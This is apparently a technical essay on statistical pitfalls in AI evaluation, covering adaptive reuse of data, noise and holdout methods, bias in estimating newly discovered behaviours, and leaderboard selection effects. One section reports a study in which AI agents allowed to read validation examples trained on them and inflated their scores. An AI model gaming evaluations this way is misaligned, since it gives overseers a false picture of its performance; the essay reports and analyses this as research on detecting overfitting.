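The choice between Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg does not yet matter for many published evaluations, because they do not use statistical methods to compare models. In 2025, a team of experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that only 16% used such methods. The reviewers recommend that designers use them, define what they are measuring, and build a representative dataset.

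In its guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry ministry (ISED) asks evaluators to report uncertainty, limitations and possible sources of error. An evaluator could follow this advice by reporting a 95% interval for each of forty scores and still leave readers unsure whether the largest difference is real. Readers would also need to know how many comparisons the evaluator made, including any left out of the charts, and whether the 95% confidence level applies to each interval separately or to all of them together.

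Anthropic writes in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that calling a model safer than its predecessor means that "it scored better on a set of evals someone built". In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), the biochemist Batalis makes a similar point by comparing evaluations with laboratory experiments, where a result from one set of cell lines may not hold for others. Petri's results may likewise depend on its seeds. A paired comparison with a suitable correction can establish that one model scored lower than another on those 181 seeds, but extending the claim to real users requires a separate argument about how the seeds resemble what users do.

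## Questions chosen after seeing the answers

Bonferroni and Holm corrections require the number of comparisons. An evaluator who reads her stored responses and then writes a new question can't supply that number, because different responses would have led her to a different question. In this simplest form of adaptive reuse, the model and its responses stay fixed and only the questions change. Even one round can make pure noise look like a strong result.

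### Freedman's paradox

The statistician David Freedman published the classic example in 1983. He filled a table of 100 rows with random numbers, using 50 columns as predictors and one as the outcome, so that no column was related to any other. Then, as many researchers do with real data, he fitted a regression with all 50 predictors, kept those with a p-value below 0.25, and fitted a second regression with only these on the same 100 rows.

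Freedman ran this ten times, and Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, ran it a thousand times. The first regression had an average p-value of 0.50, as expected for noise, but the second averaged 0.011. The second regression explained 31% of the variation in the outcome with about a dozen predictors. The standard test assumes that the researcher picked the predictors in advance, in which case a dozen noise predictors would explain about 12%.

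The second regression used a subset of the 50 predictors that was chosen using the data, from $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) possible subsets. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, concludes that significance levels do not reflect the many analyses a researcher could have carried out or left out.

### The attack on classical shadows

The theorem for classical shadows also requires that the properties be chosen independently of the results. *Predicting Adaptively Chosen Observables in Quantum Systems* (Huang, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly the method can fail without this condition. Its example is a system with $M$ qubits that behave like independent fair coins when measured along Z. For every subset of these $M$, the system has another qubit that always shows the subset's majority result. Ties aside, the true average of every qubit is 0.

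The analyst collects $N$ measurements and proceeds in two steps:

1. Ask for the average of each of the $M$ coin qubits. The estimates are all close to 0, as the theorem promises.
2. Pick out the qubits whose estimates happen to be clearly above 0, and ask for the average of the one qubit that shows the majority vote of exactly this subset.

Once $M$ is a large enough multiple of $N$, the last estimate is very likely to exceed 0.99, although the true value is 0. Of the $M+1$ questions, only the last depends on earlier results. In simulations with 10,000 measurements, the average error on the last question soon rose far above the error for questions fixed in advance.

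Nobody could build this system, since with $M = 1{,}000$ it would have more than $10^{300}$ qubits. It needs that many because the attack uses only questions about single qubits, so every possible vote needs its own qubit. An AI evaluator avoids this problem because she can write a grader that computes the vote.

### A thousand worthless detectors

Suppose she wants a simple automatic lie detector. People have labelled 1,000 of the model's responses, half of them as lies, and she has 1,000 candidate detectors, such as whether a response has an odd number of commas or a long second word. The detectors are unrelated to lying and to one another, so each has a 50% chance of being right on any response. She tests every detector on the labelled responses, reverses those that score below 50%, and takes a majority vote of all 1,000 on each response. The vote is right about 79% of the time on these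 responses, but it would be right only 50% of the time on new ones.

By chance, a detector's score typically differs from 50% by about 1.3 points, so after the reversals the average detector is right on about 513 of the 1,000 responses. Responses therefore get an average of about 513 correct votes out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 16. The majority is wrong only when correct votes fall below 500, which is 0.8 standard deviations below the average. This happens for about 21% of the responses.

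With $k$ detectors and $n$ labelled responses, the reported accuracy is about

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows this for 1,000 responses, next to the error that the simultaneous guarantee would allow if the vote had been on a fixed list with the detectors.

| Detectors | Reported accuracy of the vote | Actual error | Error allowed for a fixed list |
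|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 3 points | 5.5 points |
| 100 | 60% | 10 points | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 79% | 29 points | 7.3 points |
| 10,000 | 99% | 49 points | 8.0 points |

Picking the best single detector would have done little harm. It would score about 55%, which is within the 7.3 points, because all 1,000 detectors were on the list before she looked. The vote was not on the list, and she used her results to choose the one that best fits this sample from $2^{1000}$ possible votes, since each detector can enter as it is or reversed.

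*Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017), a survey of this field, describes a similar vote that includes only the detectors with scores above 50%. The survey generalizes the example to $k$ adaptive questions, for which the error of plain sample averages can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$. For a fixed list of $k$ questions, the error grows like $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$.

### The fewest samples that any method needs

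A more careful method than plain averaging might resist the attack. Huang, Lewis and colleagues worked out how many copies of a quantum system the best possible method needs when the analyst chooses each of $M$ properties based on the earlier answers. The table gives their results for $n$ qubits and a fixed error, leaving out constants and smaller factors.

| Properties | Copies needed |
|---|---|
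| Local: each involves a fixed, small number of qubits | The smaller of $\sqrt M$ and $\log n$ |
| Pauli: products of X, Y and Z over any number of qubits | At least the smaller of $\sqrt M$ and $n^{1/3}$; at most the smaller of $\sqrt M$ and $n$ |
| Bounded Frobenius norm | $\log M$, for any $n$ |

The $\sqrt M$ limit applies only to very large systems. With 10,000 local properties, $\log n$ reaches $\sqrt M = 100$ only when there are more than $10^{30}$ qubits. Any real device is far smaller, and physicists can cover all its local properties in advance, so the $\log n$ limit applies instead. By the formula from the original theorem, about 880,000 measurements are enough to predict all 44,550 two-qubit products on 100 qubits to within 0.1, compared with 650,000 for a list of only a thousand. The analyst can then choose among these products however she likes, because all of them are already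 covered.

There are far more products over any number of qubits, so covering them all takes more data. For them, the $\sqrt M$ applies once $n$ is around $M^{3/2}$, or about a million qubits for 10,000 products, again ignoring constants.

The squared Frobenius norm of a property is the sum of the squares of its $2^n$ eigenvalues, which are the values that measuring it can give. The sum is 1 for fidelity with a target state and $2^n$ for a product of axes. If this sum stays below a fixed limit, on the order of $\log M/e^4$ copies are enough even for adaptive questions, but nobody knows a fast way to run the algorithm that achieves this.

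The proofs of the $\sqrt M$ bounds use *fingerprinting codes*, which computer scientists developed to catch people who share pirated copies. A distributor gives every customer a copy with a different pattern of hidden marks. Some customers combine their copies into an illegal one, and the distributor examines its marks to see who took part. In an interactive code, the distributor repeats this with new marks each time until it has identified all the pirates.

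In the proof, the pirates are the records in the sample, which are a small fraction of all possible records. Each question marks every possible record with +1 or −1, and the method's answer serves as the illegal copy. An accurate answer has to agree with some of the records in the sample, so it reveals a little about which records are in the sample. After on the order of $N^2$ questions, the analyst has identified the $N$ records and can ask a question that fits only them.

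A good method can therefore accurately answer on the order of $N^2$ adaptive questions, whereas plain averages can fail after on the order of $N$. The same limit holds for ordinary data. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about $N^2$ adaptive questions from an adversary who knows the true distribution. An honest evaluator with 10,000 responses is unlikely to be constrained by a limit of around 100 million questions. The precision of the answers and what she has to give up to get them matter more to her.

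### Splitting the sample

The simplest remedy is to split the responses at random into parts and answer each question from a part that did not influence the choice of that question. This restores the ordinary guarantee but leaves fewer responses for each question. Estimating the answers to 1,000 adaptive questions to within five percentage points, with at most a 5% chance that one or more estimates miss, takes about 2,120 responses per question, or 2.12 million in total. If the 1,000 questions were fixed in advance, the same 2,120 responses could be used for all of them.

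Giving every question its own part is usually wasteful, because questions that don't depend on each other's answers can share one. You need one part per *round*, and a new round begins each time earlier answers influence the next questions. The evaluator with 1,000 detectors needs two parts, one for checking the detectors and one for testing the vote. With about 4,240 labelled responses, she would have found that the vote was right about half the time.

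Splitting requires her to know in advance how many rounds there will be. In 2014, Dwork and colleagues found an algorithm that needs about as many responses as splitting by rounds but does not require knowing where one round ends and the next begins. Splitting also requires all teams that share the responses to keep to the same division.

### Adding noise to the answers

The second remedy uses the whole sample for every question and adds random noise to each answer. The noise makes each answer less accurate, but it hides tiny deviations from 50% much better than it hides a large effect, and the attack on the 1,000 labelled responses depends on many such deviations. If the evaluator saw each detector's score with added noise (standard deviation five points), she would often reverse the wrong detectors, and the vote's accuracy on the sample would fall from 79% to about 60%.

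The theory uses *differential privacy*, a definition that researchers devised to protect individuals in statistical databases. A randomized procedure $A$ is differentially private if, for any two samples $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one response and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$P(A(x) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(A(x') \in S) + \delta$$

with small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. In other words, replacing one response hardly changes the probability of any output. The analyst then can't learn enough about particular responses to construct a question that fits them and not the wider population. Further calculations on the outputs cannot weaken this protection. Several private answers in a row also remain private together, although $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to about the square root of their number. This holds even if each question depends on the earlier answers.

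A transfer theorem links privacy to accuracy: if private answers are close to the sample averages, they are also close to the true averages, with an error of about $\varepsilon$. This is enough for a rough calculation of how much noise to add. One response can change an average by at most $1/n$, so noise of size $s$ gives each answer an $\varepsilon$ of about $1/(ns)$. After $k$ answers, $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt k/(ns)$. The noise itself adds an error of about $s$, and the two errors are equal when

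$$s \approx \frac{k^{1/4}}{\sqrt n}$$

The number of responses therefore grows like $\sqrt k/e^2$, compared with $k/e^2$ for plain averages. Dwork and colleagues proved the first transfer theorem. Bassily and colleagues later tightened the bounds and extended them to questions that are not plain averages.

The improvement is large only when there are many questions and many responses. For 1,000 questions on 1,000 responses, the rule gives noise of 18 points. That much noise would stop the attack, because the vote would be right on only about 53% of the sample, but it would also leave the answers of little use. With 100,000 responses, the noise would be 1.8 points.

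Smith also describes a slower method whose error grows only with the logarithm of $k$. It needs on the order of $\sqrt{\log|X|}\,\log k/e^3$ responses, where $|X|$ is the number of possible data points. For responses of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, $\sqrt{\log|X|}$ is only about 76. But the running time is proportional to $|X|$, which here is $10^{2500}$, so nobody could run it on text.

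### Thresholdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) combines splitting the data with adding noise. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, lets the analyst see one part of the data freely and reveals information about the rest only when estimates from the two parts differ by more than a threshold.

1. Divide the data at random into a training set, which the analyst may study freely, and a *holdout set*, which only the program can read.
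2. When the analyst asks a question, calculate the average on both sets.
3. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, with a little noise added to it, return the average from the training set. The analyst learns only that the holdout set roughly agrees.
4. If they differ by more, return the average from the holdout set with noise added, and deduct one from a budget.
5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

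Most questions end at the third step and hardly count against the budget. The number of questions can therefore be exponential in the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them count against the budget. The budget can grow almost as fast as the square of the size of the holdout set. Similarly, the quantum algorithm for properties with bounded Frobenius norm keeps a guess about the state, as Aaronson's procedure does, and corrects it only when a prediction is wrong. For the simplest such properties, every correction reveals a new direction in which the state has a probability of at least order $e^2$. Since probabilities add up to one, there can be at most about $1/e^2$ corrections.

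To test Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues repeated Freedman's mistake on a larger scale. They generated 10,000 training points and 10,000 holdout points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then predicted the label by a vote among the 500 with the strongest training correlations. Averaged over 100 runs, the classifier's accuracy on the ordinary holdout set was over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout and a threshold of four points, the reported accuracy stayed within about four points of the truth. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

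The bootstrap and cross-validation would not have prevented the error, because the analyst would still select and test on the same data. The same is true of bootstrapping the largest deviation, which gives the right threshold for a long, fixed list of questions but can't account for questions suggested by the results.

The experiment used less noise than the proof requires. For 1,000 questions, an error of five points, a 5% chance of failure and a budget of ten, the theorem requires about 69 million responses in the holdout set, while giving each question its own part of the set requires only 2.1 million. Dwork and colleagues say that the theoretical values are not meant for direct use, so anyone who uses Thresholdout with a practical sample must rely on experiments rather than a guarantee.

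The next table compares the methods for $k$ questions with error $e$, leaving out constants.

| Method | Responses needed | What the analyst gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | $\log k/e^2$ | Follow-up questions |
| Plain averages, adaptive questions | At least $k/e^2$ | Nothing |
| A separate part for each question | $k\log k/e^2$ | Most of the sample for any one question |
| A separate part for each of $r$ rounds | $r\log k/e^2$ | A free choice of the number of rounds |
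| Noise | $\sqrt k/e^2$ | Exact answers and sight of the responses |
| Thresholdout with budget $B$ | About $\sqrt B\log k/e^2$ | Sight of the holdout set |

### When people read the responses

As Smith states explicitly, the guarantee for noisy answers depends on the analyst choosing questions based on the answers and not directly from the data. AI evaluators often break this condition, with good reason, because reading transcripts is how they find behaviours that nobody thought to list. Once an evaluator has read a response, adding noise to a score doesn't hide that response from her.

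Smith gives an example in which two questions are enough to make a plain average badly wrong. The first is built so that the last digits of its answer encode the entire sample. The second question is how common those exact data points are, and the sample average is 100% when the true value is close to zero. Someone who sees only averages needs the artificial first question to do this, but someone who has read the responses can simply write a grader that returns 1 for exactly those texts. An honest evaluator would not do this on purpose, but she may do some of it by accident when she pastes examples from the sample into her grader's instructions and adjusts the wording until the grader catches every case she remembers.

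Some evidence suggests that access to the raw data makes a practical difference. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), AI agents developed models against a validation set. Agents that saw only their scores showed no overfitting on any of eight tasks. When agents could also read the validation examples and were told to maximize the score by any means, the score was inflated by more than 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The instructions changed along with the access, and some tasks became easier to exploit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading the examples.

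Adding noise to the answers would work badly for behavioural evaluation even if nobody read the replies. For twenty adaptive questions on 200,000 replies, the rule above gives noise of about 0.47 percentage points. The most common of the twenty behaviours in OpenAI's study occurred in 0.32% of replies, so the noise would be larger than all twenty rates.

Splitting still works if people read only one part. The evaluator can read half of the responses as closely as she likes, write her graders, and have a program run them on the other, locked half and return only the rates. If a rate looks odd, she may want to check whether the flagged responses are real cases. But if she reads them, any question she writes afterwards needs another locked part. The safest options are to do this check after her last question or to have someone else do it and report only how many flags were correct.

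### Every grader that fits in a hundred tokens

Another guarantee holds even when the evaluator has read every response. Dwork and colleagues note that if a sample is large enough to cover every question in some limited class, it does not matter whether the analyst chooses questions from that class adaptively. Local properties of a quantum device are one such class. For an AI evaluator, the class can be all the graders she could write in a given number of tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

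Suppose a fixed grading model follows instructions of at most $B$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. There are about $V^B$ such instructions, since those shorter than $B$ tokens add almost nothing to the count. Most are gibberish, but each one defines a grader, because the grading model returns a label whatever the instruction is. All of these graders exist before anyone looks at the sample, so together they are a fixed list. With $M = V^B$, the formula for a simultaneous guarantee becomes

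$$N = \frac{B\ln V + \ln(2/d)}{2e^2}$$

With this many prompts, the evaluator can read all the responses, discuss them with colleagues and rewrite her instructions a hundred times, because whichever grader she ends up with was already on the list. She only has to run that one, so grading takes no more work than before. Bertran and colleagues prove nearly the same bound for models that an agent builds from a short written strategy, and their argument applies unchanged to graders.

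The table assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a 5% chance of failure.

| Length of the instructions | Prompts for an error of 5 points | Prompts for an error of 2 points | Error with 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | about 24,000 | about 149,000 | 8 points |
| 30 tokens | about 70,000 | about 436,000 | 13 points |
| 100 tokens | about 231,000 | about 1.44 million | 24 points |
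| 500 tokens | about 1.15 million | about 7.2 million | 54 points |

Each extra token in the grader raises the number of prompts needed for an error of five points by about 2,300. The evaluator's 10,000 prompts are far too few for this guarantee, but OpenAI's 200,000 conversations would give an error of 5.4 points for any grader of 100 tokens. That might be useful for measuring a common habit such as flattery, but it would be useless for a behaviour that occurs in one reply in a thousand.

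Real graders often have much longer instructions, but only the tokens that the evaluator writes after seeing the sample count towards $B$. She can write a 2,000-token template beforehand, with definitions and an answer format, and leave a 30-token gap for the behaviour. Other choices made after seeing the sample also count. If she picks whichever of three grading models seems to work best on it, the list becomes three times as long, which adds about 220 prompts at an error of five points. The guarantee fails if she fine-tunes the grading model on the responses, or adds examples from the sample that exceed the token limit.

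The bound is cautious because it gives a random string of tokens the same weight as a sensible sentence. Bertran and colleagues suggest using a language model to give more likely messages more weight. This would replace $B\ln V$ with $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the language model assigns to the message. If the tokens in the evaluator's instructions had a geometric mean probability of one in twenty, 100 tokens would need about 61,000 prompts instead of 231,000. She would have to fix the language model before seeing the responses. How to build a good one for this purpose is still an open question.

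Fresh samples often need fewer prompts. At an error of five points, a single new question needs 738 fresh prompts. The 231,000 prompts that cover every grader of 100 tokens could instead supply separate samples for 134 successive questions, with the same 5% chance that any of the answers misses by more than five points. An evaluator who expects to go through fewer than 134 rounds of reading responses and asking new questions is better off keeping her prompts in separate locked parts. The bound over all graders is more useful when she can't keep any prompts locked, for example because many teams have already read the same responses.

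### The rate of a newly discovered behaviour

An audit for unlisted behaviours, such as the one in OpenAI's simulated deployment, can find only behaviours that appear in the sample. If the evaluator then estimates the rate of one of them from the same responses, the result will tend to be too high, even with a perfect grader.

Let $\lambda = Np$ be the number of cases expected among $N$ responses when the true rate is $p$, and suppose she notices the behaviour whenever it appears at least once. For a rare behaviour, the chance of this is about $1 - e^{-\lambda}$. Averaged over all possible samples, the estimated rate is correct. But the samples without a case, for which the estimate would be zero, never lead to a report. Leaving out these zeros raises the average of the remaining estimates to

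$$\frac{p}{1-e^{-\lambda}}$$

| Cases expected | Chance of discovery | Average estimate after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 100 times the true rate |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 10.5 times |
| 1 | 63% | 1.58 times |
| 3 | 95% | 1.05 times |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 1.00 times |

The bias is worst for behaviours that the audit was unlikely to find. With 10,000 responses, the lowest rate an auditor can report for a behaviour she has discovered is one in 10,000. If the true rate is one in 100,000, any rate she reports will be at least ten times too high.

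Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman’s paradox*, found the same bias in regression. They simulated data with one predictor that had a weak effect of 0.05 and seven that had none, then used a standard procedure to select predictors. When the procedure selected the weak predictor, its average estimated effect was 0.168, more than three times the true value. They point out that the procedure selected this predictor only when the data greatly exaggerated its effect, and did not select it too often.

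An audit that detects a pattern only after several cases has a similar bias, which also depends on the expected number of cases. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit of real traffic would detect anything that occurred ten times. If the audit detects a behaviour with five expected cases, the estimated rate is on average 2.1 times the true rate. At their threshold rate, which gives 20 expected cases, the bias is less than 1%.

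This bias can also make a useless fix look successful. Suppose a model has 200 unlisted behaviours, each with a true rate of one in 100,000 responses. In 10,000 responses, the evaluator can expect about 20 cases, spread over about 19 of the behaviours. The developers retrain the model to remove these 19, and she tests the new model on 10,000 fresh prompts. Even if the retraining did nothing, she should expect only about two cases of the 19 behaviours, a drop of about 90% in their measured rate. She would also find about 17 behaviours that she had not seen in the first sample, and might wrongly conclude that the retraining caused them.

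If any single case would have led to discovery, she can partly correct the estimate by solving

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-e^{-\lambda}} = \text{number of cases found}$$

Three cases then become 2.8, two become 1.6 and one becomes 0. A single case is therefore almost no evidence of how common the behaviour is. The correction also relies on a guess about what she would have noticed, and if she tailored the grader to the cases she had read, it can't undo that.

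A fresh sample removes both problems. The evaluator freezes the grader, draws new prompts from the same distribution and reports the rate from these alone, since including the original responses would bring back part of the bias. The new estimate is correct on average but may be imprecise. For a behaviour with a rate of one in 100,000, nine out of ten fresh samples of 10,000 would contain no cases, and the rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.03%, thirty times the true rate. To test whether a fix worked, the evaluator should run both the old and the new model on the fresh prompts, so that the old model's rate is also free of the bias.

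## Benchmarks reused for years, by people and by AI agents

Developers test a model on a public benchmark, look at its score, adjust the model and test again. Many teams may do this with the same few thousand items for years. Each new model is in effect a new question about the same evaluation sample, namely how often that model gets the items right. This is adaptive reuse, because earlier scores influence the next model.

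In the worst case, reusing a benchmark could inflate scores substantially. By the formula for the vote of worthless detectors, a cheat who saw 1,000 scores on 10,000 yes-or-no items could make random guessing look ten points better than it is. Researchers who checked older benchmarks found much less overfitting than that, but reuse has misled people in some newer cases.

### Fresh copies of old tests

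CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes. For years, researchers had chosen models by their scores on its test set. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set as close to the original as they could. Accuracy was 4 to 10 points lower on the new set across a broad range of models. Newer models with higher original scores lost less.

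The same researchers then extended the work to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they report that accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, while the ranking of the models hardly changed.

Either overfitting to the old test sets or harder new images could explain the drops, but the pattern across models helps to separate the two. Each one-point gain in accuracy on the old test went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new test for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. If developers had won their last few points by fitting quirks of the old images, the gains on the new tests would have been smaller than those on the old. The most likely cause is therefore that the new images were slightly harder and weaker models lost more accuracy on them. This evidence can't rule out overfitting that inflated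 every model's score by the same amount. Whatever the cause, anyone who used the old ImageNet scores to estimate accuracy on new photographs would have been wrong by more than ten points.

Kaggle, a data-science competition website, offers a cleaner test. Competitors see their scores on one part of the test data while they work, and a hidden part decides the final ranking. Both parts come from the same distribution, so harder data cannot explain a drop in score between them. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), a 2019 study by Roelofs and colleagues of about a hundred competitions found little evidence of substantial overfitting. But a typical competition lasts only months, so it is a milder test than a decade of reusing ImageNet.

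Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, deliberately tuned models on the test set, which textbooks forbid. They trained eight model designs for each of five benchmarks, using 30 random choices of settings, such as the learning rate, on each of 30 random splits of the data, for a total of 36,000 trained models. For each split, they picked the best settings once by validation score and once by test score. Picking by test score inflated the result on every benchmark, but usually by less than the result varied for other reasons, such as which examples fell into the test set. Both methods often picked the same model.

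Rankings held up as long as everyone tuned on the test set, but a comparison between a team that did and a team that didn't would be unfair. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found overfitting of this kind in about 40% of the tuning runs it reanalysed. The effect was usually mild, but in a few runs the tuned settings did worse on new data than the defaults.

### Why reuse did so little harm

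*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that when models make nearly the same mistakes, none is likely to beat the others by much through luck alone. If a thousand models gave identical answers, testing all of them would be equivalent to testing one. Real models can come close to this. If two models are each wrong on 10% of images and both wrong on 9%, the errors in their measured accuracies have a correlation of 0.89 and mostly cancel when the models are compared. The same happens when two models are audited on the same prompts.

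Benchmarks with many classes are also harder to exploit, because learning that an answer is wrong rules out only one class. This reveals the right answer to a yes-or-no question but leaves 999 possible classes on ImageNet.

*Rip van Winkle's Razor*, by Arora and Zhang, proposes an explanation based on short descriptions. In it, an imagined referee knows the field well but has learned nothing since the benchmark appeared. If a few words are enough to tell this referee how to build the winning model, overfitting is limited for the same reason it is with graders that fit in a hundred tokens. This is hard to check with human researchers, because nobody can make an expert forget ten years of results. An AI agent starts each run with no memory of earlier runs, so experimenters can run the test directly.

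### Research agents and 32-token summaries

Bertran and colleagues did this with Claude Opus agents on eight tasks. The agents classified film reviews, census records, artificial gene data, and images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also trained a small language model, an image generator and a model of human preferences.

1. An *explorer* agent edits training code, trains a model and receives its score on a validation set. It repeats this up to several hundred times.
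2. Whenever the explorer reaches a new best score, a *compressor* agent reads the full record and summarizes the winning strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens.
3. A *reproducer* agent gets only this summary and the training data, and builds the model again.

A separate holdout set, which no agent ever saw, confirmed that these explorers had not overfitted.

The explorers reached 41 new best scores in all. With 32-token summaries, the reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, in 38 of the 41 cases. Doubling the summaries to 64 tokens left that count unchanged. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. The summary for the film reviews names a public language model to fine-tune, a few settings and little else. The strategy for training a language model involved about 30 choices that differed from the defaults, yet performance held up when the summary was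 cut to 16 tokens, and collapsed only at eight.

The 5% margin is lenient for some tasks. Bertran and colleagues also ran reproducers with a blank summary on six of the tasks. On film reviews, these reached 91.1%, within 5% of the best reported result of about 94.3%, so a reproducer could have passed without learning anything from the summary. The gene data are more informative, since reproducers with a blank summary reached about 62% accuracy and the best strategies reached about 75%.

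The formal guarantee is weak for 32-token summaries. With 5,000 validation examples and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound for every possible summary of that length allows an error of about 19 points, and it covers only the reproducer's model. The case for short descriptions rests mainly on the experimental results.

### One bit of feedback

A second experiment restricted what the explorer could learn instead of what it could pass on. In 2015, Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder as a safer kind of leaderboard that releases a new, rounded score only when a submission beats the best so far. Bertran and colleagues reduced the feedback to a single bit, which told the explorer only whether its latest model was a new best.

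This permits a much stronger guarantee. The explorer's choices can depend on the validation set only through the sequence of bits, so each possible sequence leads to one model, and all these models together form a fixed list. Bertran and colleagues allowed at most 50 tests and seven improvements, and set both limits in advance. The first test always counts as an improvement. By the $j$-th improvement, the only open question is which of the other 49 tests were the remaining $j-1$ improvements. The number of possibilities is

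$$N_j = \binom{49}{j-1}$$

and the union bound gives an error of at most

$$e_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/d_j)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of validation examples and $d_j$ is the share of the failure probability set aside for the $j$-th improvement. With $n = 5{,}000$ and a total failure probability of 5% divided equally among the seven, the error grows as follows.

| Improvement | Possible sequences | Largest error |
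|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 3rd | 1,176 | 3.6 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 points |
| 5th | about 212,000 | 4.2 points |
| 6th | about 1.9 million | 4.5 points |
| 7th | about 14 million | 4.7 points |

All seven limits hold at once with 95% probability. Splitting the 5,000 examples into 50 separate parts would leave 100 for each test, with an error of about 19 points. The ladder does better because most tests end in "no improvement", and the explorer learns very little from a long run of identical replies.

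On all eight tasks, the explorers did at least as well with one bit as with full scores. The agents seem to have been choosing between strategies whose effects were large enough to show up in a single bit. On the five classification tasks, validation and holdout accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points. A tighter version of the bound, which uses the fact that accuracies near 100% vary less, gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and every observed difference was within its margin.

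Neither experiment can rule out that Claude saw parts of these public datasets during training, which would be another way for information to leak. Bertran and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because the agents improved gradually and very short summaries failed, but they recommend repeating the work on data collected after the model's training ended.

### When agents overfit on purpose

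The short-description theory predicts that gains from exploiting a validation set should not survive compression. To test this, Bertran and colleagues used the explorers that could read the validation examples. Some of these had much smaller validation sets, such as 200 CIFAR-10 images instead of 5,000, with a tenth mislabelled. The explorers soon began training on the validation examples, which produced the inflated scores at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

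Reproducers with 128-token summaries failed to match the explorer at every one of these 38 checkpoints. They also failed at 6 of the other 64, so 38 of their 44 failures were correct warnings. The summaries could convey a good training method but not the contents of the validation set.

The experiment involved training on the test data, one of the crudest forms of overfitting, so it gives little evidence about whether short summaries would expose subtler forms. Agents can also find real improvements that depend on the test conditions. In a 2026 study of programs optimized by language models, 16 of 53 gains did not carry over to held-out conditions.

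### The best of 27 variants

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A user sends a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into a score for each AI model, adjusting for the strength of the models it was compared with. New prompts arrive every day, so memorizing old ones should help little.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found a different weakness. Some companies tested many private variants of a model on the leaderboard and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4, not counting 16 more on a separate leaderboard for images. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

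Suppose the 27 variants are equally good. Their scores still differ by chance, and the developer keeps the highest. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected error of the best of $k$ scores, in standard errors, is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,k\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. For $k = 27$ this is 2.0. The best variant's published score would on average be two standard errors too high, although none of the variants is any better than the others.

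| Equal variants | Expected excess with separate votes | Chance that the winner's 95% interval lies wholly above its true score | Expected excess with errors correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors | 5% | 0.18 standard errors |
| 10 | 1.54 | 22% | 0.49 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 50% | 0.63 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 72% | 0.71 |

The last column shows why the same practice does less harm on a benchmark like ImageNet. Every variant answers the same items there, so the scores of similar models share most of their sampling error. On Chatbot Arena, different users test each variant with different prompts, so the errors are close to independent.

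Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice on the real leaderboard under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% margin of about 20 points, or a standard error of about 11, so the 17-point difference could easily be due to chance. With scores this uncertain, the highest score among 27 equally good variants would be about 21 points too high.

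Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that identical models should be expected to have overlapping intervals. That is true, but a developer can still exploit the random differences between them by picking the highest score. Arena's stronger objection is to the estimated size of the boost. In the simulation by Singh and colleagues, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points higher than a single submission, but Arena says this figure depends on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. Arena estimates the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks as new votes arrive. A rough calculation supports this estimate. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest score among 50 equal variants would be about 14 points too high.

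New votes dilute the bias only slowly if the leaderboard keeps counting the old ones. After 3,000 votes in testing and 3,000 after release, half of the bias remains. Arena promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Reporting a score from the new votes alone would remove the bias at once.

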